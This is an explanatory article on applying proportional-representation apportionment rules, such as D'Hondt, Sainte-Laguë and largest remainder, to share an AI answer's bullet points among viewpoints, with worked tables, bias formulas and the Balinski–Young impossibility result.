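# Proportional representation methods for dividing AI answers among viewpoints

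## What would it mean to share out a model's answer like seats in a parliament?

Proportional representation is the principle that a party's share of the seats in a parliament should match its share of the votes. An exact match would usually require fractions of a seat, so every country that follows the principle needs a rule for rounding. Some of the rules in use go back to the 1790s. The same rules could in principle determine how much of an AI model's answer goes to each side of a disputed question.

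*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose wider access to education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income, and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. Suppose a chatbot has room for ten bullet points in its answer to the same question. It could give all ten to the minimum wage, the most popular choice, or split them about evenly among the four proposals, three, three, two and two. It could also divide them in proportion to the survey results, but the minimum wage would then get five and a half bullet points.

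### Parties, votes and seats

A viewpoint, meaning a distinct answer or position on the question, corresponds to a party in an election. Its support, the number that the allocation is meant to follow, corresponds to the party's votes. A slot is one indivisible unit of output, such as a bullet point or a place in a ranked list, and corresponds to a seat. An apportionment method is a rule that turns shares of support into whole numbers of slots.

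What each viewpoint would get before any rounding is its exact share:

$$\text{exact share} = \frac{\text{support for the viewpoint}}{\text{total support}} \times \text{number of slots}$$

For the inequality question, the exact shares of the ten points are 5.5 for the minimum wage, 2 for education, 1.5 for basic income and 1 for tax cuts. Education and tax cuts get exactly their shares, while the minimum wage gets at least five points and basic income at least one. The minimum wage and basic income have equal claims to the remaining point, so the split is either 6–2–1–1 or 5–2–2–1. Other questions need no rounding. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use a made-up question about car-free streets on which opinion divides 50–30–20, which fits ten points exactly. Gallagher (1991) points out in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral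 Systems* that such exact fits are rare in elections.

The analogy is loose in places. Someone has to write the list of viewpoints, whereas parties put themselves on the ballot. Each seat in parliament also carries one vote wherever its holder sits, but readers probably give the first bullet point in an answer more attention than the tenth.

Dividing a model's answer proportionally among viewpoints is also mostly untried. The closest precedent is an informal article by Peters, *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for prototypes and proposes, among other things, that several language models vote on a shared text. *Latent Objective Induction and Diversity-Constrained Selection* (Alpay and Sarioglu, 2026) describes a related method in working software. Its search system gives each country one search keyword, distributes the rest in proportion to weights, and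 assigns any left over to the countries with the largest fractional remainders. This is a real apportionment method in an AI product, but it divides keywords among countries rather than an answer among opinions. No deployed chatbot is known to do the latter. It is therefore useful to distinguish what mathematicians have proved about elections, what researchers have built and tested in AI, and what only seems likely because text resembles a parliament.

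### Slots, length and chance

Instead of slots, a scheme could divide airtime, the amount of text each viewpoint receives. A 300-word answer could give the minimum wage 165 words, education 60, basic income 45 and tax cuts 30, without any rounding. Words are whole units too, but 300 of them behave like a parliament of 300 seats. Gallagher notes that as the number of seats per constituency grows, every proportional formula approaches perfect proportionality, and the choice of formula stops mattering. The main limit with airtime is that a small share may be too short to make sense. A viewpoint with 1% support would get three words, too few to explain it.

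Choosing the size of the unit is difficult in practice. Peters considers letting models vote on each word fragment, but sees that a model with little weight would keep losing mid-sentence, so its view would never come out coherently. If models vote on whole sentences instead, two of them will hardly ever propose the same one, even when they agree. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, use sentences for measurement. They cluster the sentences of book reviews by content and record the fraction in each cluster, which is a workable measure of how much space each perspective gets. Prompts can also determine this space, perhaps unintentionally. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt that requires each sentence to convey a different perspective. A model that followed it literally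 would give every perspective one sentence, regardless of how much support each has.

The remaining candidate is the probability that an answer states a given viewpoint. A single answer may then contain only one viewpoint, and the viewpoints are shared out across many answers. If a thousand people ask about inequality, roughly 550 hear the case for the minimum wage and 100 hear the case for tax cuts. A probability can take any value, so no rounding is needed, but each person hears only one side.

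This last option makes sense only with some idea of how a language model produces text. The model writes in tokens, typically fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Every complete answer therefore has some probability of appearing, and the whole collection of possible answers with their probabilities is the model's output distribution. The same viewpoint can appear in thousands of wordings. To find its overall chance one adds up the probabilities of all the texts that state it, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) do in *Sample What You Say*:

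$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of the text $y$, and $\varphi(y)$ is the outcome that the text states.

Simply telling a model what the shares should be may not work. When Arabi and colleagues described a biased coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, a small model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Special training lowered this to 4.1%. The same model could usually name the correct distribution when asked, and larger models without the training sampled no better. So a chatbot might report the survey on inequality accurately in a list, yet give answers in very different proportions when a thousand people ask it one at a time.

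### How feedback training favours the majority

Most chatbots have been trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the output distribution. Slocum and colleagues describe it in three steps. First, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers in line with those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

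Suppose a share $p$ of the raters prefers answer $y$ to a single alternative. Slocum and colleagues prove that the best possible result of this training has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the starting model was indifferent, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are no longer 4 to 1 but 4 to the tenth power, about a million to 1. The majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time.

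The starting model can also distort the result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability however many people like it. Even with $\beta = 1$, where the exponent is harmless, an answer that 80% of raters prefer but that started with a 1% chance ends with a chance of about 4%. So the trained model may not follow the majority of raters either, though with the usual settings it mostly should.

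Peters shows the same effect without algebra. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a majority vote on each prompt separately would never recommend emojis. A proportional method that tracked the raters across prompts would recommend them on about 40% of prompts.

Slocum and colleagues propose fixing this by splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control diversity separately. In theory, one setting restores proportionality. In their experiments, quality fell as diversity rose, so the best results came between that setting and ordinary training. They also note that raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time and that much of this disagreement was probably noise rather than a difference of outlook, which is a reason not to want full proportionality here.

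Another approach is to keep several reward models. With this in mind, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* how to reduce many people's rankings of answers to a few. For example, with 1,000 people and ten final rankings, they require that an answer 300 people place in their top two be in the top two of at least three final rankings. They prove that this is always achievable. The matching requirement for head-to-head comparisons, that three final rankings agree with 300 people who prefer one answer to another, can be impossible to meet.

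### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

The standard vocabulary for this topic comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism requires a response to include every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The definition applies to slots and airtime because it concerns the contents of a single response, but it determines only which answers appear. If all four proposals on inequality are reasonable, one bullet point for each is enough, and the other six can be divided in any way. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the risk of false balance, where a poorly supported claim gets the same weight as a well supported one, and suggest stating the support for each answer.

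A model is steerable if it faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asks it to argue as a supporter of basic income, that view gets all ten points instead of sharing them with other views.

Distributional pluralism divides probability among responses so that the model is as likely to give a certain response as a given group of people, the reference population, would be. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model would often express common opinions even when they are harmful, and that it is unclear whose opinions a general-purpose chatbot should match. They also compared several models of the time before and after alignment training, and in nearly every case the training had moved the answers further from those of human populations. Sorensen (2025) reports the same tendency in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*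 and presents a training method meant to counter it.

An answer with ten bullet points divided among viewpoints in proportion to a survey would not exactly fit the definition of either Overton or distributional pluralism. It would present many views in a single response, as in Overton pluralism, and give each view its share, as in distributional pluralism. A model can do well on coverage and badly on proportions. Majer and colleagues found that some models covered nearly the full range of points in human book reviews but gave the rarer ones too little room. Researchers have so far paid more attention to probabilities than to the make-up of single answers. When Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by type of pluralism, they made 18 entries under distributional, 16 under steerable and only 4 under Overton.

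### Measuring the distance from proportion

Political scientists have a common yardstick for how far an allocation departs from proportion, the Gallagher index, also called the least squares index. With $v_i$ for a party's percentage of the votes and $s_i$ for its percentage of the seats, it is

$$\text{index} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - s_i)^2}$$

Zero means perfect proportion and 100 is the maximum. In Gallagher's example, one party wins 60% of the votes and 64% of the seats, and the other wins 40% and 36%. Each is off by 4 points, so the squares add up to 32, half of that is 16, and the index is the square root, 4. Because the gaps are squared, a few large ones count for more than many small ones. Eight parties that are each off by 1 point give an index of only 2, although their gaps add up to the same total. Elections between 1979 and 1989 averaged 1.0 in West Germany and 16.6 in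 the United Kingdom.

On the inequality question, giving all ten points to the minimum wage scores 37.1 and the near-even split scores 20.6. Both 6–2–1–1 and 5–2–2–1 score exactly 5, so the index does not settle where the tenth point belongs. A measure that limits how over-represented any viewpoint can be would give the point to the minimum wage, because 60% of the slots for 55% of the support is a smaller excess relative to support than 20% for 15%. Trinity College Dublin's *Least squares index* acknowledges that different measures do not always rank allocations the same way. Gallagher argues that no neutral measure can identify the best electoral formula, because each formula embodies its own idea of proportionality.

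### What a scheme has to decide

Before this arithmetic can start, someone must decide what the viewpoints are. A position with 9% support has an exact share of 0.9 of a slot and a good chance of getting one. If it is counted as three variants with 3% each, all three may get no slot. Election analysts meet a version of this problem when official results lump small parties together. Trinity College Dublin's *Indices.xls*, a guide to calculating the index, gives the example of Burkina Faso's 2020 election, where 104 tiny parties won 11.5% of the votes between them. Treating them as one party raises the index from 8.16 to 11.48, even though the votes and seats are the same.

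Support also needs a source, such as a public survey, experts or the weight of evidence, and a survey needs a reference population. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match the average across groups while misrepresenting each group. If one group favours an option by 80% to 20% and an equally large group rejects it by the same margin, a model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split. OpenAI has a written rule on how much attention its models should give to different perspectives, but the rule doesn't assign a number to each viewpoint.

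The rule that converts support into slots comes last. For the inequality question, the D'Hondt method gives the tenth point to the minimum wage, while Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder both leave the minimum wage tied with basic income and need a tie-break.

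## How do the main methods turn shares of support into whole slots?

D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder can each give a different result from the same survey. Suppose 100 people choose among five viewpoints, with 47 choosing A, 27 B, 16 C, 7 D and 3 E, and the answer has ten slots. The exact shares are 4.7, 2.7, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.3 slots. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 5–3–2–1–0, which is one slot too many. D'Hondt removes D's only slot, Sainte-Laguë removes one of A's, and largest remainder removes one of C's.

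### The three calculations

D'Hondt is a divisor method. It divides each viewpoint's support by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the ten slots to the ten largest quotients, shown here in bold.

| Divide by | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **47** | **27** | **16** | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | **23.5** | **13.5** | **8** | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | **15.67** | **9** | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 4 | **11.75** | 6.75 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
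| 5 | **9.4** | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7.83 | 4.5 | 2.67 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| Slots | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

It is also possible to fill the slots one at a time. Each goes to the viewpoint with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{support}}{\text{slots so far} + 1}$$

A starts with 47 and wins the first slot. Its quotient then drops to 23.5, so B wins the second with 27. The tenth slot goes to C, whose 8 narrowly beats A's 7.83. D, with 7, would not have won a slot until the twelfth.

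Sainte-Laguë works the same way but uses the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on.

| Divide by | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **47** | **27** | **16** | **7** | 3 |
| 3 | **15.67** | **9** | **5.33** | 2.33 | 1 |
| 5 | **9.4** | **5.4** | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | **6.71** | 3.86 | 2.29 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 5.22 | 3 | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Slots | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After a viewpoint wins its first slot, its quotient now falls to a third instead of a half, so smaller viewpoints win slots sooner. D wins the seventh slot. C wins the tenth with a quotient of 5.33, just above A's 5.22, so A misses a fifth slot.

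The largest remainder method starts from the Hare quota, which is total support divided by the number of slots, or 10 people here. Each viewpoint gets one slot for every full quota of supporters, and the slots left over go to the viewpoints with the largest remainders.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Full quotas | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
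| Remainder | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Extra slot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Slots | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Each of these rules has variants. The Droop quota, which *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (2018) lists beside the Hare quota, divides total support by one more than the number of slots. In this example it gives the same 5–3–1–1–0. Modified Sainte-Laguë replaces the first divisor with 1.4 to make a first slot harder to win, as Djukanović (2017) explains in *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting*. Here D loses its slot, which produces the D'Hondt result. Adams' method is equivalent to giving every viewpoint one slot and sharing out the rest by D'Hondt, according to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016). It therefore gives 4–2–2–1–1 and is the only rule here that gives E a slot.

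### A common divisor

*Apportionment and Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Peters, 2025) describes divisor methods in a second way, which gives the same results and makes the difference between the methods easier to see. Each method looks for a common divisor, which serves as the number of supporters per slot. It divides every viewpoint's support by this divisor, rounds the results, and adjusts the divisor until the slots add up to ten.

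D'Hondt divides each viewpoint's supporters by the same number and rounds down. A divisor of 10 supporters per slot fills only seven slots, so the divisor has to be smaller. Dividing by 7.9 gives the five viewpoints 5.95, 3.42, 2.03, 0.89 and 0.38 slots, which round down to 5–3–2–0–0. Any divisor above 7.83 and up to 8 gives the same result.

Sainte-Laguë divides each viewpoint's number of supporters by a common divisor and rounds to the nearest whole number. A divisor of 10 fills eleven slots, one too many, so the divisor has to rise. Dividing by 10.5 gives 4.48, 2.57, 1.52, 0.67 and 0.29, which round to 4–3–2–1–0. To get its first slot under D'Hondt, a viewpoint needs at least as many supporters as the divisor, while under Sainte-Laguë half the divisor is enough. D's seven supporters therefore get no slot under D'Hondt, where the divisor is 7.9, but get one under Sainte-Laguë because seven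 is more than half of 10.5.

The tables agree with this account because of a one-line rearrangement. If $v$ is a viewpoint's support and $d$ the price, then under D'Hondt the viewpoint gets at least $k$ slots exactly when

$$\frac{v}{d} \ge k, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \frac{v}{k} \ge d$$

A viewpoint therefore gets one slot for each of its quotients $v/1, v/2, v/3, \dots$ that is at least as large as the support required per slot. Sainte-Laguë starts rounding up to $k$ at $k - \tfrac12$, so its divisors are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. Doubling them all gives 1, 3, 5 and so on, which doesn't change the ranking of the quotients.

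### What each rule minimises

Each of the three results is the best one by some measure of error.

| Measure | D'Hondt 5–3–2–0–0 | Sainte-Laguë 4–3–2–1–0 | Largest remainder 5–3–1–1–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps from exact shares, in slots | 2.0 | 2.0 | **1.8** |
| Largest ratio of slot share to support share | **1.25** | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Squared error over all supporters | 0.115 | **0.067** | 0.071 |

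Largest remainder stays closest to the exact shares. Peters gives a theorem that it minimises the sum of the gaps, and also the sum of the gaps squared or raised to any higher power. Its score on the Gallagher index is therefore always the lowest possible. In this example it scores 6.0, compared with 6.8 for each of the other two methods.

D'Hondt minimises the largest over-representation. C has 16% of the support and 20% of the slots, a ratio of 1.25, and any other way of filling the ten slots would make the largest ratio higher. *The Maximin Support Method* (Sánchez-Fernández, Fernández García and colleagues, 2018) describes the same property as maximising the support for the least supported winner. Each of C's two slots represents eight people, whereas a slot for D would represent only seven.

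Sainte-Laguë looks at individual supporters. With ten slots and 100 people, everyone's fair share is a tenth of a slot. Under the Sainte-Laguë result each supporter of A has 4/47 of a slot, or 0.085, each supporter of D has 0.143, and supporters of E have nothing. The method minimises the sum of the squared differences over all 100 people:

$$\sum_i v_i\left(\frac{s_i}{v_i} - \frac{S}{V}\right)^2$$

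where $v_i$ is the support for viewpoint $i$, $s_i$ its slots, $V$ total support and $S$ the total number of slots. Djukanović proves a version of this for each slot in turn and considers Sainte-Laguë arguably the fairest of the classical divisor methods for that reason.

The three measures differ in how relevant they are to an answer meant to show the spread of opinion. D'Hondt's measure depends only on the most over-represented viewpoint, so the ten people whose views are missing from the answer don't affect it, whereas each of them adds to the squared error.

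### Staying within quota

An allocation stays within quota if every viewpoint gets its exact share rounded down or up. With an exact share of 4.7, A should get four or five slots. All three results above pass this test. This is a natural requirement for a chatbot's answer because a reader who knows the survey results can check it from that answer alone.

Largest remainder always passes, since it rounds everything down and then adds at most one slot per viewpoint. Divisor methods can fail. Suppose 82% of people hold one viewpoint and three others have 6% each. The exact shares are 8.2 and three times 0.6, but the ten-slot results are:

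| Method | 82% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest remainder | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D'Hondt gives the majority all ten slots, because even its tenth quotient, 8.2, is larger than the 6 of each minority viewpoint. Sainte-Laguë leaves the majority more than one slot short of its proportional share. Largest remainder stays within quota but leaves out one of the three equally popular minority viewpoints, and a tie-break would have to decide which.

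Failures also occur with less lopsided support. In *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) give an example with support of 48, 39, 7 and 6, where D'Hondt gives the largest party six of ten seats although its exact share is 4.8. However, Peters notes that D'Hondt never gives less than the exact share rounded down and is the only divisor method with that guarantee. Adams is the only one that never gives more than the exact share rounded up, so no divisor method guarantees both.

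With more slots and one dominant viewpoint, the choice of rule can matter a good deal. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2019) gives an example in which six parties share twenty seats and the largest party's exact share is about 16.1 seats. Adams gives that party 14 seats, largest remainder 16, Sainte-Laguë 17 and D'Hondt 18. This one example doesn't show whether the rules tend to favour large or small viewpoints on average.

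### When a longer answer drops a viewpoint

House monotonicity means that adding a slot never takes one away from any viewpoint. The name refers to the US House of Representatives, for which American politicians devised all three rules under other names. D'Hondt's method is Jefferson's, Sainte-Laguë's is Webster's, and largest remainder is Hamilton's. If a chatbot's method has this property, a user who asks for a longer version of an answer will not find fewer points for any viewpoint.

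Largest remainder does not have this property. Take three viewpoints with support in the ratio 6:6:2.

| | First (6) | Second (6) | Third (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of ten slots | 4.29 | 4.29 | 1.43 |
| Slots out of ten | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exact share of eleven slots | 4.71 | 4.71 | 1.57 |
| Slots out of eleven | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The smallest viewpoint loses a slot in the longer answer, although support for each viewpoint is unchanged. Adding one slot raises each large viewpoint's exact share by 0.43 but the small one's by only 0.14. The large viewpoints' remainders are now bigger than the small one's, so it no longer gets the extra slot it had received for having the largest remainder.

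The effect is worse in the running example because a viewpoint disappears. Under largest remainder, E gets one slot in a 15-slot answer, none in answers of 16 or 17 slots, and one again at 18 slots. Someone who asked for 16 points instead of 15 would lose the only mention of E.

Under Hamilton's method, a state can lose seats when the House grows, which is called the Alabama paradox. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022) recount in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* that the chief clerk of the US Census Office applied the method to the 1880 census for every House size from 275 to 350. He found that Alabama would have fewer seats in a House of 300 than in one of 299.

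Divisor methods cannot produce the paradox, because the table of quotients stays the same whatever the number of slots. A longer answer keeps the slots already assigned and gives each extra one to the viewpoint with the next largest quotient. Adding slots also lowers the common divisor, and dividing a viewpoint's support by a smaller number never gives it fewer slots.

Largest remainder has a related problem when a viewpoint leaves the list. Suppose a user in the running example isn't interested in B, and the developer removes it along with its three slots. The other four viewpoints had 5–1–1–0. Reapplying largest remainder to them with the remaining seven slots gives 4–2–1–0, so A loses a slot to C although nothing about either viewpoint has changed. Peters describes a historical case in which Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and the House grew by the five seats Oklahoma deserved, but New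 York lost a seat and Maine gained one. Divisor methods avoid this problem too, so removing B and its slots from the Sainte-Laguë result leaves the other viewpoints' slots unchanged.

*Apportionment Methods* argues that the paradox is often only a matter of perception, and that D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë have paradoxes of their own. In the 6:6:2 example, each result taken alone is as close to the exact shares as whole slots allow. A reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, unlike voters in a state that loses a seat when the House grows. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that lets people expand or shorten its answers, because they can compare the versions on the screen.

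### When support changes

Population monotonicity, in the version that Gölz and colleagues use, means that a viewpoint whose support rises or stays the same must not lose slots while one whose support falls or stays the same gains them. If a chatbot draws on a regularly repeated survey, it would be odd for a viewpoint to gain supporters but lose a slot to one that had lost supporters.

Under the largest remainder method, a group can gain support and still lose a seat to a group whose support fell. In an example of Peters's with ten seats, groups of 145, 340 and 515 people get 2, 3 and 5 seats. When the groups change to 147, 338 and 465 people, they get 1, 4 and 5 seats. The large drop in the third group causes this by changing every group's exact share of the seats, which changes the order of the remainders.

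A stricter version of the property compares growth rates, so it also covers cases in which both sides grow. Gölz and colleagues point out that Virginia grew by about 1.1% and Maine by about 0.7% between 1900 and 1901, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

Divisor methods satisfy both versions because they use the same divisor for every viewpoint. A viewpoint whose support is unchanged can lose a slot only if the divisor rises and can gain one only if the divisor falls. The divisor cannot do both at once, so no slot can pass between two viewpoints whose support is unchanged. The proof for changing support extends this idea.

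### The Balinski–Young theorem

Largest remainder stays within quota but fails both monotonicity tests, while the divisor methods pass both tests but can break quota. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no apportionment method can both always stay within quota and be population monotone. Their proof also assumed that a larger state never gets fewer seats than a smaller one. Gölz and colleagues later gave a short proof that doesn't need this assumption.

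Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey. Viewpoint M has 824 supporters, and viewpoints W, X, Y and Z have 44 each. With ten slots, M's exact share is 8.24 and each of the others has 0.44. A rule that stays within quota must give M either eight or nine slots.

If the method gives M nine slots, the last slot goes to one of the small viewpoints, for instance Z. In a second survey that differs only in that Z has 222 supporters, M's exact share falls to 6.99 and Z's rises to 1.88, so M can have at most seven slots and Z at most two. That leaves at least one slot for W, X or Y, none of which had any before. This breaks population monotonicity, because M has lost slots and one of these three has gained one, although support for both is unchanged.

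If the rule instead gives M eight slots, two small viewpoints, for instance Y and Z, get one each. If W and X then drop to one supporter each and nothing else changes, M's exact share rises to 9.02, so it must get at least nine slots, and at most one is left for Y and Z. One of them loses its slot while M gains one, again with no change in the support for either. Both ways of filling the original ten slots lead to a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

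This proof needs five viewpoints. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, shows that four are enough if the answers being compared can differ in length. It is still unknown whether four are enough when all the answers have the same length. With only three viewpoints, such as for, against and undecided, there is no conflict, because Sainte-Laguë then always stays within quota.

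The milder demand of house monotonicity is compatible with quota for any number of viewpoints. Balinski and Young's own quota method of 1975 achieves this by filling slots one at a time as D'Hondt does, while skipping any viewpoint that would exceed its exact share rounded up at that length. In the running example it gives 5–3–2–0–0, the same as D'Hondt. Harrenstein and colleagues compile the properties of these rules:

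| Method | House monotone | Population monotone | Never below quota | Never above quota | Within quota for three viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remainder | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D'Hondt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sainte-Laguë | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adams | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quota method | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theorem means that, with four or more viewpoints and AI answers of varying length, a developer cannot guarantee both that every viewpoint gets its exact share rounded up or down and that none loses a point to another without a change in support to justify it. Varshney lists four options: use a divisor method and tolerate some quota violations, keep quota and accept that a paradox will occur somewhere, settle for a weaker or approximate guarantee, or introduce chance.

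Djukanović reports that people generally treat monotonicity as the more important property in elections, and that quota violations under divisor methods seem rarer in practice than monotonicity failures under quota methods. The case is less clear for chatbots. Hardly any reader will compare this month's answer with last month's, whereas a politician who loses a seat to a paradox will notice. A quota violation is visible in a single answer, as with the 82% majority that got 70% of the points. House monotonicity probably matters more to readers than population monotonicity, because people often ask for a shorter or longer version of an answer, and a method can satisfy it whether or not it also satisfies quota.

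### The order of the slots

Divisor methods also produce an order. Because they award slots one at a time, they determine which viewpoint comes first, second and third as well as how many slots each one gets. For the running example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | A | B | A | C | A | B | A | A | B | C |
| Sainte-Laguë | A | B | C | A | A | B | D | A | B | C |

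Djukanović points out that this order does not depend on the number of seats. So a reader who stops early has read exactly what the method would have given for an answer of that length. Someone who reads three points has seen A, B and C under Sainte-Laguë, but only A and B under D'Hondt. A program could also use a divisor method without knowing how long the answer will be, since choosing the next viewpoint requires only the support figures and the number of slots each viewpoint already has.

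Largest remainder determines only how many slots each viewpoint gets, so a developer could put the ten slots in any order, including all five of A's first. Running the rule again for every length would not produce a consistent list either, because E would have to be removed when the list grew from fifteen points to sixteen.

Manufacturers face a similar problem when one production line must alternate between several products in fixed proportions. Gölz and colleagues note that such a schedule resembles a house-monotone apportionment method, with production slots as the seats. Harrenstein and colleagues study another turn-taking method, adapted from an election law that the logician Gottlob Frege drafted around 1918. Each round adds every viewpoint's share of support to its running score, gives the slot to the viewpoint with the highest score, and subtracts 1 from that score. In the running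 example the list begins A, B, C, A, as under Sainte-Laguë. A viewpoint never has more slots than its exact share rounded up, but with four or more viewpoints, one can have fewer than its exact share rounded down.

A proportional order doesn't divide readers' attention proportionally. Suppose the second point gets half as much attention as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Viewpoint A, with 47% support, then receives 54% of the attention under Sainte-Laguë and 61% under D'Hondt.

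## Which viewpoints gain and which lose from rounding?

On average, D'Hondt gives popular viewpoints more than their exact share and Adams' method gives them less, while Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder favour neither popular nor unpopular viewpoints. Mathematicians measure this effect as seat bias, the gap between the slots a viewpoint of a given rank receives and its exact share, averaged over many different surveys. In the example with support of 47, 27, 16, 7 and 3, the most popular viewpoint has an exact share of 4.7 slots and gets five under D'Hondt, a gap of 0.3.

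### The seat-bias formula

Let $r$ be the fraction at which a divisor method starts rounding up, which is 1 for D'Hondt, $\tfrac12$ for Sainte-Laguë and 0 for Adams. Schuster, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2003), in *Seat biases of apportionment methods for proportional representation*, found that with $n$ viewpoints the $k$-th largest gains on average

$$\left(r-\tfrac12\right)\left(\frac1k+\frac1{k+1}+\dots+\frac1n-1\right) \text{ slots}$$

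For the largest of five viewpoints, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 is about 2.28. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by D'Hondt's factor of one half gives about 0.64.

| Rank | Average support | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | +0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 25.7% | +0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 15.7% | −0.11 | 0 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 9.0% | −0.28 | 0 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 4.0% | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |

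The formula assumes that every division of support is equally likely. It describes very large parliaments, although Schuster and colleagues found it accurate enough once there are at least twice as many seats as parties. They inferred the formula for four or more parties from computer calculations. Drton and Schwingenschlögl later proved in *Asymptotic Seat Bias Formulas* (2005) that it holds as the number of seats tends to infinity.

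The bias of largest remainder with the Hare quota, which isn't a divisor method, also disappears as the number of slots grows. In short answers, both this method and Sainte-Laguë slightly disadvantage the smallest viewpoint, which often gets no slots. With five viewpoints and ten slots, the smallest viewpoint loses about 0.1 slots, according to the correction terms that Schuster and colleagues give. They consider effects of this size irrelevant in practice, which is reasonable for a parliament. But in this example the smallest viewpoint's average exact share is only 0.4 slots, so it loses about a quarter of its share.

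Balinski and Young's quota method is not neutral in this way. Harrenstein and colleagues call it notoriously biased against small parties.

### Where the extra slots come from

The average by rank is of limited use to a designer who already has the survey results. Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods*, gives a formula for a viewpoint whose share of support $p$ is known. He averages over the number of seats instead of over possible elections, so he doesn't need to assume that all divisions of support are equally likely. The average gain is

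$$\left(r-\tfrac12\right)(np-1)$$

Under D'Hondt, every viewpoint loses an average of half a slot to rounding down, whatever its size. With five viewpoints, these losses total 2.5 slots. The method then lowers the common divisor until the answer is full, which redistributes the 2.5 slots in proportion to support. A viewpoint with 47% support loses 0.5 slots and gets back 1.175, a net gain of 0.675. A viewpoint with 3% also loses 0.5 but gets back only 0.075, a net loss of 0.425. *Pot and Ladle* (Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki, 2018) compares this to a potluck dinner where all guests contribute equally but serve themselves with ladles of different sizes.

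A viewpoint neither gains nor loses on average if its support equals the mean, which is 20% when there are five viewpoints. Its gain or loss therefore depends on the number of viewpoints as well as its own support. If a developer divides the opposition to a 47% viewpoint into nine positions instead of four, the 47% viewpoint's average bonus under D'Hondt rises from 0.675 to 1.85 slots. Largest remainder with the Droop quota also favours large viewpoints, but less strongly. Its bias is $p - 1/n$ slots for a viewpoint with support $p$ among $n$ viewpoints, or 0.27 slots for the 47% viewpoint among five.

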